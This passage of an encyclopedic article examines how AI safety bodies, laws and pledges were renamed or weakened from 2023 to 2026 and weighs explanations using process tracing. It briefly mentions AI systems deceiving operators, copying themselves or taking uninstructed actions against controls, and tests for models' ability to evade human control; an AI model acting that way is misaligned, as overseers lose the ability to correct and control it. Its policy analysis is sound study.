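# Retreat and reframing by AI safety institutions, 2023 to 2026

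## The safety institutions and their opponents, 2023 to 2026

AI safety institutions are public bodies, law-making efforts, company policies and funders whose stated purpose includes preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the AI safety institutes, government teams that test the most capable AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Over the next three years, several safety institutions changed their names, remits, rules or demands. During the same period, people who thought AI regulation harmful or premature organised against it, first through essays and later through lobbying, election spending and public office. Whether this opposition caused the changes depends on what each institution could do before it changed and which of its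 opponents were active by then.

### Why governments built testing bodies

The immediate occasion was the release of the chatbot ChatGPT by the American company OpenAI in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute. The case for the institute was roughly that companies were building powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to make them safe. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the firms that made them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Only governments had the very sensitive knowledge needed for national security tests, and a government that did not understand the technology would regulate it badly. On this argument, the state should do its own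 testing and use the findings to inform any later rules.

Technology policy scholars call the problem behind that last step the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to steer before anyone knows its effects, but hard to steer once they are clear. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, presented the new British, American and Singaporean bodies as a way to avoid the dilemma, because they would gather information about the risks early.

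The governments at Bletchley, including China's, endorsed a declaration about "frontier" models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of their time. It covered deliberate misuse and the possibility that a system might not do what its makers intended, with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British institute opened on the summit's second day, 2 November. The Prime Minister had announced it on 26 October, according to the minister's letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023).

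"AI Safety Institute" was the body's third name in seven months. It had started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and become the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The Center for AI Safety remarked at the time that the body's purpose had stayed the same, so a new name alone is weak evidence that an institution has changed course.

Other countries copied the model quickly. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024, and treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. In November 2024, experts from nine countries and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. CSIS, a Washington think tank, had previewed the meeting in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

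### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

The central activity is evaluation: an institute's staff give a model tasks and observe what it can do. Where possible they do this before the public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. The UK government named four areas for its first tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** Could the model help a malicious person carry out a cyberattack, or acquire a chemical or biological weapon?
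- **Societal impacts.** Does it produce biased answers, invade privacy, manipulate people or damage trust in institutions?
- **System safety and security.** Do the developer's safeguards hold when a determined user tries to break them?
- **Loss of control.** Could the system deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene, so that people can no longer reliably stop or correct it?

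This list is the baseline for any later claim that the British institute narrowed its work. It is broad, covering both discrimination and loss of control over AI systems, and the document included both "safety and security" from the start.

Besides running tests, the institutes did research, worked on standards and exchanged information. The British institute published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse. The British institute also served as the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

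No first-wave institute received the power to forbid anything. The UK government wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Companies shared information with it voluntarily, and a developer could still release a model after seeing an alarming test result.

Unlike the national safety institutes, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It opened in early 2024, has a safety unit and evaluates models much as an institute does, but it also enforces the EU AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* drew this contrast, and added that the Office has to balance safety against other aims, such as promoting the use of AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) used a comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes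 the data and then sets national standards, whereas a safety institute can test models but has no authority to set standards.

Araujo and colleagues argued that having no regulatory powers kept the institutes small, expert and quick, and spared them the political fights that come with regulating an important industry. They also thought that government status helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refused risked stricter enforcement later. If they are right, an institute's influence depends partly on a credible threat of enforcement by others, so opponents can weaken it by persuading companies that no law is coming, even if its budget and mandate stay the same.

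A body without a regulator's statutory duties is also easy to reorganise. In July 2026 the British Prime Minister broke up the department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The institutes also differed in size. Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million until 2030 for the British institute, and $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff for the American one. Two years later, the American allocation was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget according to ABC News.

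The safety institute model drew early criticism from opposite directions. In October 2024, a month before the American presidential election, Araujo and colleagues listed complaints including that specialising in safety might neglect competitiveness and innovation, that it might neglect fairness and bias, and that closeness to industry might compromise the testers' impartiality. They also foresaw a possible second wave of institutes more interested in innovation, and pointed to France, which had already recast the next full summit as an "AI Action Summit". Some of the movement away from "safety" as the leading word therefore began before Donald Trump returned to office.

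### Who opposed AI regulation

The organised opposition consists of people and groups working together to block or reverse what AI safety advocates want. It includes ideological opponents, firms with money at stake, and politicians with the authority to act on that ideology or those financial interests.

The opponents' doctrine took shape in 2023. "Effective accelerationism", a loose movement that began online, held that faster technological growth is good and that attempts to slow it are the real danger. The best-known statement of a related view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published that October, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He argued that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to more deaths. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had also argued that people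 who sincerely worry about AI end up serving large companies that want rules to keep smaller competitors out.

Safety advocates answer that a catastrophe, unlike a delay, may be permanent, and that the purpose of the tests is to find out which fear is justified. The two sides disagree most sharply over licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Accelerationists have much less to object to in a testing body that cannot block a release.

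Firms and investors have a plainer motive, since audits, liability and delay cost money. Their first large campaign was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the bill as combining third-party safety determinations, a shutdown requirement and civil penalties. Venture investors and large developers lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

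However, "the industry" is too coarse a name for these actors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has helped to fund the campaign for stricter rules. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the American testing centre more money and support, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the campaign against strict rules. Andreessen is both an ideologue and an investor, and his conduct alone does not show whether he acted from conviction or financial interest.

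Elected allies matter because only officeholders can sign or veto bills and rename or defund institutions. Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. Since then he has preferred what he calls "self-policing", which was the basis of a voluntary pact with leading companies in September 2026. He also issued an order in 2026 that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

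But deciding against a safety measure does not make an official one of the opponents. Newsom is a Democrat. Britain's Labour government declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 because it lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, and renamed its institute the same week. Lobbying, Washington or a government's own hopes for economic growth may have influenced either decision, and finding out which did requires evidence about that particular decision.

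### The election money

In August 2025 the opponents gained their own election fund, Leading the Future. It is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry fund that had spent heavily in 2024. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter that draws on other outlets' reporting, describes a main committee, one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife were among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, with money from Anthropic and others, backed candidates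 who favoured stricter oversight.

Both networks spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional elections of November 2026. The results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* look better for Leading the Future at first sight:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
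| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and had little record on AI, so its success rate mostly reflects whom it chose to support. Its most prominent victory is also hard to interpret. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

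By the autumn the money had become a liability. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks had largely withdrawn direct support in most general election contests, though a committee linked to Leading the Future still spent $4.8 million on a South Carolina Senate race that its candidate lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Within weeks, members of both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

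This money came too late to explain California's veto, which preceded Leading the Future by eleven months, or the renamings of the British and American institutes, which preceded it by six months and two months. Fear of such a fund might have influenced these decisions, since Fairshake had already shown what one could do, but supporting that claim would require evidence that the decision-makers were thinking about it.

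### Retreat and reframing

A *retreat* is a loss of scope, powers, money or binding duties. A *reframing* is a change of name, vocabulary or stated purpose, with or without a retreat. Commentators often treat the two as the same. Seth and Sankarapu, for example, list the renamed institutes and the changing summit titles as signs of a "verification retreat", though they acknowledge that each change had an independent cause. Such changes are evidence of reframing, and the same paper reports that outside testing of models' behaviour, including the British institute's, had grown.

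The change from "safety" to "security" shows why the distinction is needed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. On those definitions, an institute that really moved from safety to security would stop working on loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa believes something close to this happened, and argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the British and American bodies now attend only to security risks.

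Later evidence complicates her claim. The AI Security Institute describes its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", which are not limited to attacks, although a mission statement is weak evidence of its daily work. In October 2026 the American centre helped to write federal guidance on AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions against their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system in such an incident is the source of the trouble, not its target. The guidance therefore covers loss of control under another label. Yet ABC News reported three weeks later that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, so its vocabulary, subject matter and capacity had not changed together.

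Each case therefore needs three checks:

1. **Name.** Did the title or the official vocabulary change?
2. **Remit.** Which harms, models or developers did the institution cover before, and which did it cover afterwards?
3. **Powers or resources.** Did it lose or gain money, staff, access to models, or duties that it could impose or had accepted?

An institution's starting point matters as much as the change. Safety institutes never had a veto over releases, so they could not lose one. SB 1047 never became law, so California gave up a demand between 2024 and 2025, not an existing protection. The table lists the cases alongside the state of the opposition at the time of each change.

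| Date | Case | Change | The opposition at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2023 | Licensing of AI developers in Washington | OpenAI's chief executive asks senators for a licensing agency; Congress creates none | Accelerationist writing under way |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | California's AI bills | Governor vetoes SB 1047, then signs the lighter SB 53 | Firms and investors campaign against SB 1047 |
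| February 2025 | International summits | "Safety" at Bletchley gives way to "Action" in Paris and, in 2026, "Impact" in Delhi | Trump three weeks in office |
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | Becomes the AI Security Institute | Trump less than four weeks in office |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Trump in office; Leading the Future not yet launched |
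| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work | Becomes Coefficient Giving | Leading the Future three months old |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Governor signs a law on frontier developers | Leading the Future raising money for 2026 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's safety policy | Company drops its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards | Both election networks active |

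## Six explanations and how to test them

An institution may change when its opponents are most active, but for reasons unrelated to them. At least six explanations are plausible for the changes of 2023 to 2026. Each is worth stating in its strongest form, because a weak version is easy to rule out.

Of the six explanations, accommodation of organised opposition attributes the most influence to the opponents. A safety institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models and on a minister for its money, so it has strong reason to avoid making powerful enemies. If its leaders can reduce hostility by giving up a word or a contested demand, and still keep the testing, the concession is worthwhile. A prudent official with Fairshake's example in mind might concede before anyone had made a threat.

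A change of government is a simpler explanation. New ministers have their own beliefs about AI, the authority to act on them, and ordinary political reasons to relabel or dismantle what their predecessors built. If they already regarded "safety" as a pretext for control, they would have made the same change even if the opponents had kept silent.

A government that has nothing against safety work may still retreat from it for economic or foreign-policy reasons, because it wants data centres, a trade agreement or good relations with Washington more. Finance or foreign ministry officials may make the decision with little thought for AI risk.

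Commercial lobbying is harder to separate from organised opposition, because the same firms often take part in both. Organised opposition aims to stop or reverse AI regulation in general, whereas a firm lobbying for commercial reasons may want to remove one costly clause from a bill and accept the rest. Competition can also push a developer to retreat without any lobbying. A developer that has promised to stop training under certain conditions risks losing customers, staff and investors to rivals that made no such promise, and its restraint may protect nobody if those rivals keep training.

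The most flattering explanation is that institutes and legislators learned more about the risks or about what regulation can do. For example, testers might find that models help with cyberattacks sooner than expected, or legislators might conclude that a bill asks developers for assurances that nobody can yet give. This explanation deserves to be taken seriously because governments set up the institutes to learn, and two years of gathering information would be wasted if a body never revised its remit.

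Finally, a change may only clarify what the body already did. "Safety" can cover anything from offensive chatbot answers to human extinction. Security was among the British institute's concerns from the start, and an institute whose staff spend most of their time on weapons, hacking and safeguards could adopt the word "security" in good faith.

### Accommodation and imposed change

These explanations can combine, and the most important combination is that of opponents and a new government. The sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued in 1996 that a lasting countermovement is likely when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten somebody's interests, and its opponents can find political allies. The Bletchley summit was a sign of success, and licensing proposals threatened firms with real costs. So the safety institutions' early progress probably helped create the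 opposition they later faced.

Opponents can help put allies in office as well as look for them there. *Opportunity for Whom?* (Ramos 2008) reports that Meyer and Staggenborg also held that movements can alter political alignments and so create opportunities. Suppose that opponents of regulation fund a candidate who wins, and an appointee of the new government orders an agency to drop the word "safety". The opposition and the change of government are then both causes, because the opposition acted through the change of government. But the agency dropped the word because it was ordered to, not to accommodate anyone.

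*Strategic accommodation* is a change that an institution or its sponsor chooses to reduce opposition and keep what it values most. An *imposed change* is one ordered by someone with authority over the institution, whatever the institution wanted. Critics who accuse an agency's leaders of losing their nerve are assuming accommodation, and if the change was imposed, they are blaming the wrong people.

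Accommodation and imposed change are hard to tell apart when a minister makes the decision. If a minister renames an institute to shield its testing from critics, that is accommodation by its sponsor, even if the staff dislike the name. If the minister gives the same order because he or she agrees with the critics, the change is imposed. The announcement looks the same in both cases, and the difference is more likely to show later in what happens to the institute's funding and staff.

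Several explanations can also be true at once. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, gives the example of a sneeze, which may come from an allergy, a cold, sudden bright light or any mixture of these, so evidence of bright light does not rule out a cold. Similarly, Goldstone (2004) describes how state actors, allied groups, countermovements and the public all influence what a movement achieves. Evidence that a government wanted investment is therefore not evidence that it ignored the opponents. The useful question about any one cause is whether the change would have come in this form and at about this time without it.

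### Changing the label and keeping the work

Organisations under pressure have more options than giving in or resisting. Christine Oliver, a management scholar, sorted them in 1991 into five responses, running from the most passive to the most active:

- Acquiescence: the organisation does what the pressure demands.
- Compromise: it bargains, or meets part of the demand.
- Avoidance: it hides its non-compliance or shields its work from inspection.
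- Defiance: it openly refuses.
- Manipulation: it tries to change the people pressing it or the demand itself, for example by co-opting critics.

Compromise and avoidance are the responses closest to strategic accommodation, because in both the organisation gives something up, or appears to, so that it can keep the rest. Full acquiescence is further from it because it may leave the organisation with nothing to keep. Anthropic's funding of a campaign for stricter rules would count as manipulation in Oliver's sense, because the company was trying to change the political pressures around it. The term doesn't imply dishonesty.

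An institute may also change its name to win allies. David Snow and colleagues introduced the term *frame alignment* in 1986 for the ways a movement links its own account of the world to the interests, values and beliefs of the people it hopes to attract. It can connect its cause to a related concern that those people already hold, or it can replace its old account with a new one. An AI institute might do the first by adopting the word "security", which could attract officials who already worry about hostile states and organised crime. It would do the second if it came to treat attackers as its only concern. Snow and colleagues were explaining how movements recruit individuals, so applying the idea to a government agency stretches it, but an agency might still change its vocabulary out of ambition as well as fear.

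The theory most relevant to renaming comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many formal structures exist because society expects them. Organisations adopt these structures to gain legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival. When outsiders' expectations fit badly with the daily work, organisations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*. An institute has decoupled its label from its work if it changes its name while the same people run the same tests.

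Decoupling describes a result without specifying its cause. Staff can quietly continue their work under a new name whether they chose it to placate critics or a hostile minister forced it on them. An agency may also do the reverse, keeping its name and mission statement while its staff leave and its research stops. Decoupling is easy to confuse with clarification because the work stays the same in both cases, but in clarification the new label describes that work accurately. If a "security" institute still studies how a system might escape control without any attacker, its name is decoupled from its work to that extent.

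Similar changes in several countries are also hard to interpret because institutions copy each other. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* treats growing similarity among organisations as a possible outcome of ideas and practices spreading between them. One government may have renamed its institute in imitation of another, without facing the same opponents. Schneiberg and Clemens observed that scholars of institutions had worked harder to demonstrate associations than to distinguish the mechanisms behind them.

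### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for making that distinction within a single case. The investigator writes down the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and then looks for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) suggests starting with a timeline and illustrates the method with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is found dead.

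An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove it. Fitzroy Simpson, the chief suspect, passes one such test because he carried a possible murder weapon. But somebody drugged the stable boy with opium, using a curry to hide the taste, and only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry that night. Simpson was an outsider, so he fails that test.

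Passing a *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it only a little, because such evidence is usually missing even when the explanation is true. The curry is an example of this too, since it strongly supports the claim that the plot began inside the household.

How much a clue proves depends on background knowledge. Straker had a surgical knife on him when he died. If it is extraordinary for a horse trainer to carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse; if it is merely odd, the knife is what Collier calls a *straw in the wind*, which makes such a plan only slightly more likely. Real investigations often end up with straws in the wind, because hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws when there is considerable doubt about them (Mahoney 2012).

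If an institute was renamed to accommodate its opponents, whoever made the decision must have known of the opposition beforehand, which makes that knowledge a hoop test. A smoking gun would be a memo, written before the decision, that proposed dropping the word "safety" so that named critics would leave the testing programme alone.

In 2010 Bennett had described passing a hoop test as necessary for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. Four years later he called that wording misleading, because nobody can be completely certain that a political explanation is true or false. He preferred to treat the tests as matters of degree, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form the rule is:

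posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an explanation are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. If the ratio is one, even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

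In Bennett's illustration, an explanation has a 40% chance of being true, so the prior odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. He supposes that a smoking gun would turn up 20% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% if it is false. Finding it therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 4 and posterior odds of about 2.67, which raises the probability to 73%. If the search finds nothing, the ratio is 0.80 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84, and the probability falls only to 36%. To raise the probability from 40% to 95%, an investigator would need evidence more than 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false.

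Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival better. For instance, a renamed institute could get a larger budget after a hostile takeover, but this is much more likely if the minister was protecting it. Weak clues can also add up. Three independent clues, each twice as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of eight and would raise a probability of 40% to about 84%. The clues must be independent, so ten news reports that repeat one press release count as one clue.

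The arithmetic requires an explanation to be either true or false, which is awkward when causes combine. A counterfactual claim avoids this problem. For example, "Without the opposition, the government would have kept the name" is true or false even if trade policy also contributed.

Some methodologists object that numbers give false precision, and in politics the probabilities are mostly informed guesses. Bennett himself later concluded, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, that explicit Bayesian process tracing "holds promise, but not yet proof" of better results. Its main benefit is probably that it makes people ask how likely the evidence would have been if they were wrong.

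### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the evidence to expect if each explanation were the main cause.

| Explanation | Timing | Decision-maker | Internal documents | Budget | Behaviour once pressure changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation of opposition | After opponents become a credible threat | The institution, or a sponsor who wants it to survive | Discussion of particular opponents and what to concede to them | Steady or higher for the work that matters most | Old language or demands return when opponents weaken |
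| Change of government | Soon after new officials take office, alongside other reversals | New ministers or their appointees | Instructions from above; plans that predate the election | Follows the new government's priorities, up or down | The change lasts until the government or its policy changes |
| Economic or foreign-policy aims | Near a trade negotiation, investment deal or summit | Head of government, or a finance, trade or foreign ministry | Briefings that weigh safety against growth or an ally's wishes | Money moves towards industry and adoption | Policy shifts when the deal closes or collapses |
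| Commercial lobbying or competition | After a costly draft clause or a rival's advance | Legislators handling the clause; in a company, its executives | Wording that firms requested; estimates of costs or lost sales | Money stays while costly duties shrink | Duties return if competitors must accept them too |
| Learning | After test results, a consultation or a failed attempt | Leaders acting on technical or legal advice | Findings that staff circulated before the decision | Money moves towards newly discovered risks | Only new evidence brings a reversal |
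| Clarification | At almost any time, often during a review | The institution's own leaders | Older plans that already describe the "new" remit | Little change | The same work continues throughout |

Several of these predictions overlap. A steady budget is consistent with accommodation, clarification and some forms of commercial lobbying, so it is mainly evidence against the explanation that the government wanted to shrink the work. Knowing who made a decision is more useful for establishing whether the change was imposed than why.

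How an institution behaves after the pressure on it changes may be the most revealing evidence, because the people who made the original decision could not arrange it in advance. If an institution gave up its demands only to appease opponents, it has a reason to revive them when those opponents lose influence. This test became possible in the United States in late 2026, when AI election money became a liability and the Democrats won Congress. An institution that does not revert may still have accommodated its opponents, since new names and weaker laws are hard to undo.

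The opponents may not weaken much, either. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 55 American gun control and gun rights groups, found that both sides grew during policy fights but the side with steadier revenue kept growing longer. If AI politics resembles gun politics, wealthy donors could keep up the pressure long after public attention fades, which would delay the test.

### Why timing and stated motives prove little

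Time order makes a good hoop test, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Leading the Future fails this test as an explanation for the renamings of the British and American institutes, because it came after both. Passing the test shows only that a proposed cause came early enough to have had an effect.

In the four weeks before the British institute changed its name in February 2025, Trump took office and governments held the Paris summit. The Labour government had been in power for seven months and wanted economic growth. We would expect a change at about that time whether the cause was American pressure, the opposition's new strength in Washington, Labour's economic hopes, or the institute reviewing its work after fifteen months. The timing therefore barely helps us choose between these explanations.

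Blatter nevertheless argues in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* that timing should be central to the method, because causes connect to their effects through continuous processes in space and time. This is persuasive when events follow each other closely. If a draft contains the word "safety" on Monday, an investor telephones the minister on Tuesday and the word is gone on Wednesday, the order of events suggests that the call led to the deletion. Two public announcements a few weeks apart do not show a continuous process connecting them.

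Official statements of motive are similarly weak evidence. A minister who renamed an institute to please its opponents would probably say that the new name describes its work more accurately, and so would a minister who really did rename it for accuracy. The statement should therefore barely change anyone's opinion. Opponents' claims of victory deserve the same caution, because opponents have donors and followers to impress. Statements that could hurt the speaker, such as a minister's admission of having yielded to a company, are stronger evidence, as are private messages written before the decision, when nobody yet needed a public justification.

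Such messages rarely become public, so their absence from the record means little unless someone has had a real chance to find them. A published archive of the minister's correspondence that never mentioned the opponents would count against accommodation, but finding no mention of them when the department has released nothing barely changes how likely that explanation is.

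## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave his reasons in a press release, a letter and a statement to Parliament, all within ten days. They are better evidence of what he wanted the institute to do than of his motives, because anyone can check his account of its work against its founding remit of 2023 and what it did later.

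### Two weeks in February 2025

On 11 February the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain's refusal was the more surprising, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). The British government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security.

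Two days later, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. It linked the change to the Trump administration's turn away from safety as a primary goal. Kyle had already supplied a statement for the renaming, calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress".

He made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and one of its first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of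 Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

The same release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude assistant in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, but a separate government unit had negotiated the agreement.

On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He said the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". His written statement to Parliament that day, headed AI Security Institute, made most of the same points but included a compliment that was not in the letter: "US companies have led the way in taking security risks seriously". The same day, The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that ministers had put off a law on advanced AI, and that Labour sources blamed Trump's election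 for the delay.

Vance's speech probably came too late to cause the renaming. The Axios report followed only two days later, and by then the government had a new name, a plan for a joint team with the Home Office and a ministerial quotation ready for release. Earlier events could have caused it. Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, and in January 2025, the month he took office, the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI.

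It is clearer that Kyle made the decision. He told Parliament, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and told Onwurah that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, endorsed the change in the press release. But the chair of a government body is unlikely to criticise his own minister in a press release, so the endorsement doesn't show whether the institute had asked for the new name, accepted it or argued against it.

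### What the remit lost and gained

In November 2023, the UK government set out four areas for the institute's first tests. The table compares them with what Kyle and his department announced in February 2025.

| Subject | Test areas of November 2023 | Announcements of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included, and listed first |
| Other crime | Cybercrime only | Fraud and child sexual abuse added, with a new team |
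| Developers' safeguards | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Missing on 14 February, included on 24 February |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Included | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence he promised a "renewed focus". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This misdescribes the official remit. Besides the planned tests for bias, the founding document suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for it. The institute also acted on this interest. Meyer found that it had invited grant applications on such subjects, including the concern that AI might reinforce social biases when transport or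 emergency services used it.

Kyle's claim is more accurate as a description of the institute's priorities. Bias was one item within one of the four test areas, and weapons and hacking came first in the original list as well. The institute could therefore drop bias without changing the work of most of its staff.

Hogarth said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Whether that is true depends on what "security" means. Lin and colleagues define it as protection against deliberate attack, and by that definition the claim leaves out loss of control, one of the four original areas. If security means protection from any grave danger to the public, Hogarth was roughly right, and he did go on to speak of "serious risks to the public". The government seems to have used the word in both senses.

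Every risk named in the press release of 14 February involved a human wrongdoer, which encouraged the narrower reading. Meyer fairly inferred from it that the institute no longer appeared to focus on "AI running amok". Kyle contradicted this in his letter to Onwurah. Citing the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government could not ignore them. He may always have intended to keep the subject, or the first reactions may have persuaded him to say so. Either way, anyone who relies on the press release alone will overstate how far the remit narrowed.

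The exclusion of freedom of speech is the oddest part of the announcement, because the subject had not been among the institute's test areas. The minister had little reason to mention it if he only wanted to describe the work more accurately, but more reason if he expected critics to accuse the institute of policing opinions. Allies of Trump often made that accusation against efforts to moderate online content. Britain also had its own quarrels about free speech, however, so the phrase might have been meant for a domestic audience. The exclusion is therefore only weak evidence that Britain was accommodating the Trump administration.

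### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the new remit. He told Meyer that bias, discrimination and invasions of privacy were well-established harms that the government had promised to address through the AI Safety Institute. He said the government now appeared to be signalling that these harms were no longer a priority, and that it was unclear whether it still had any plan to deal with them.

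Kyle replied in his letter that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly). This only partly answers Birtwistle's complaint. Neither programme, as Kyle described it, would examine the most advanced models for bias before their release, which the institute was well placed to do because it had access to them.

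The other line of criticism came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), was less worried about what the institute had dropped than about what it might do in the name of security. She expected the partnership with the defence laboratory to expand military use of the most advanced models. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in these models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that unsafe systems would be declared safe after superficial tests.

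Khlaaf also wanted evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships". The Anthropic agreement gives her point some support, because the government was promoting Anthropic's products for use in public services while its own testers examined the company's models for danger. The testers belonged to a different unit, which helps, but the same minister was responsible for both and announced both on the same day.

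### The work after the renaming

The institute kept up its research on loss of control after February 2025, so it did not confine itself to attackers and criminals. The research agenda it published in May 2025 covered criminal misuse, as Kyle had promised, but also autonomous systems and "human influence", the study of how AI might persuade, deceive or manipulate people. Manipulation had belonged to the "societal impacts" area of the 2023 remit, so the institute kept part of that area even though it dropped the work on bias.

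The institute also started the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research into making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment is central to AI safety in the older sense, since the problem exists even when no criminal or hostile state is involved. The fund began with over £15 million and later grew to as much as £27 million, some of it from partners outside the British government.

The most direct evidence of the institute's daily work is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it released in December 2025. Its staff had continued to test whether models have the abilities that they would need to evade human control. They used three groups of tasks:

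- **Precursor skills**, which a model would need before it could do something more dangerous.
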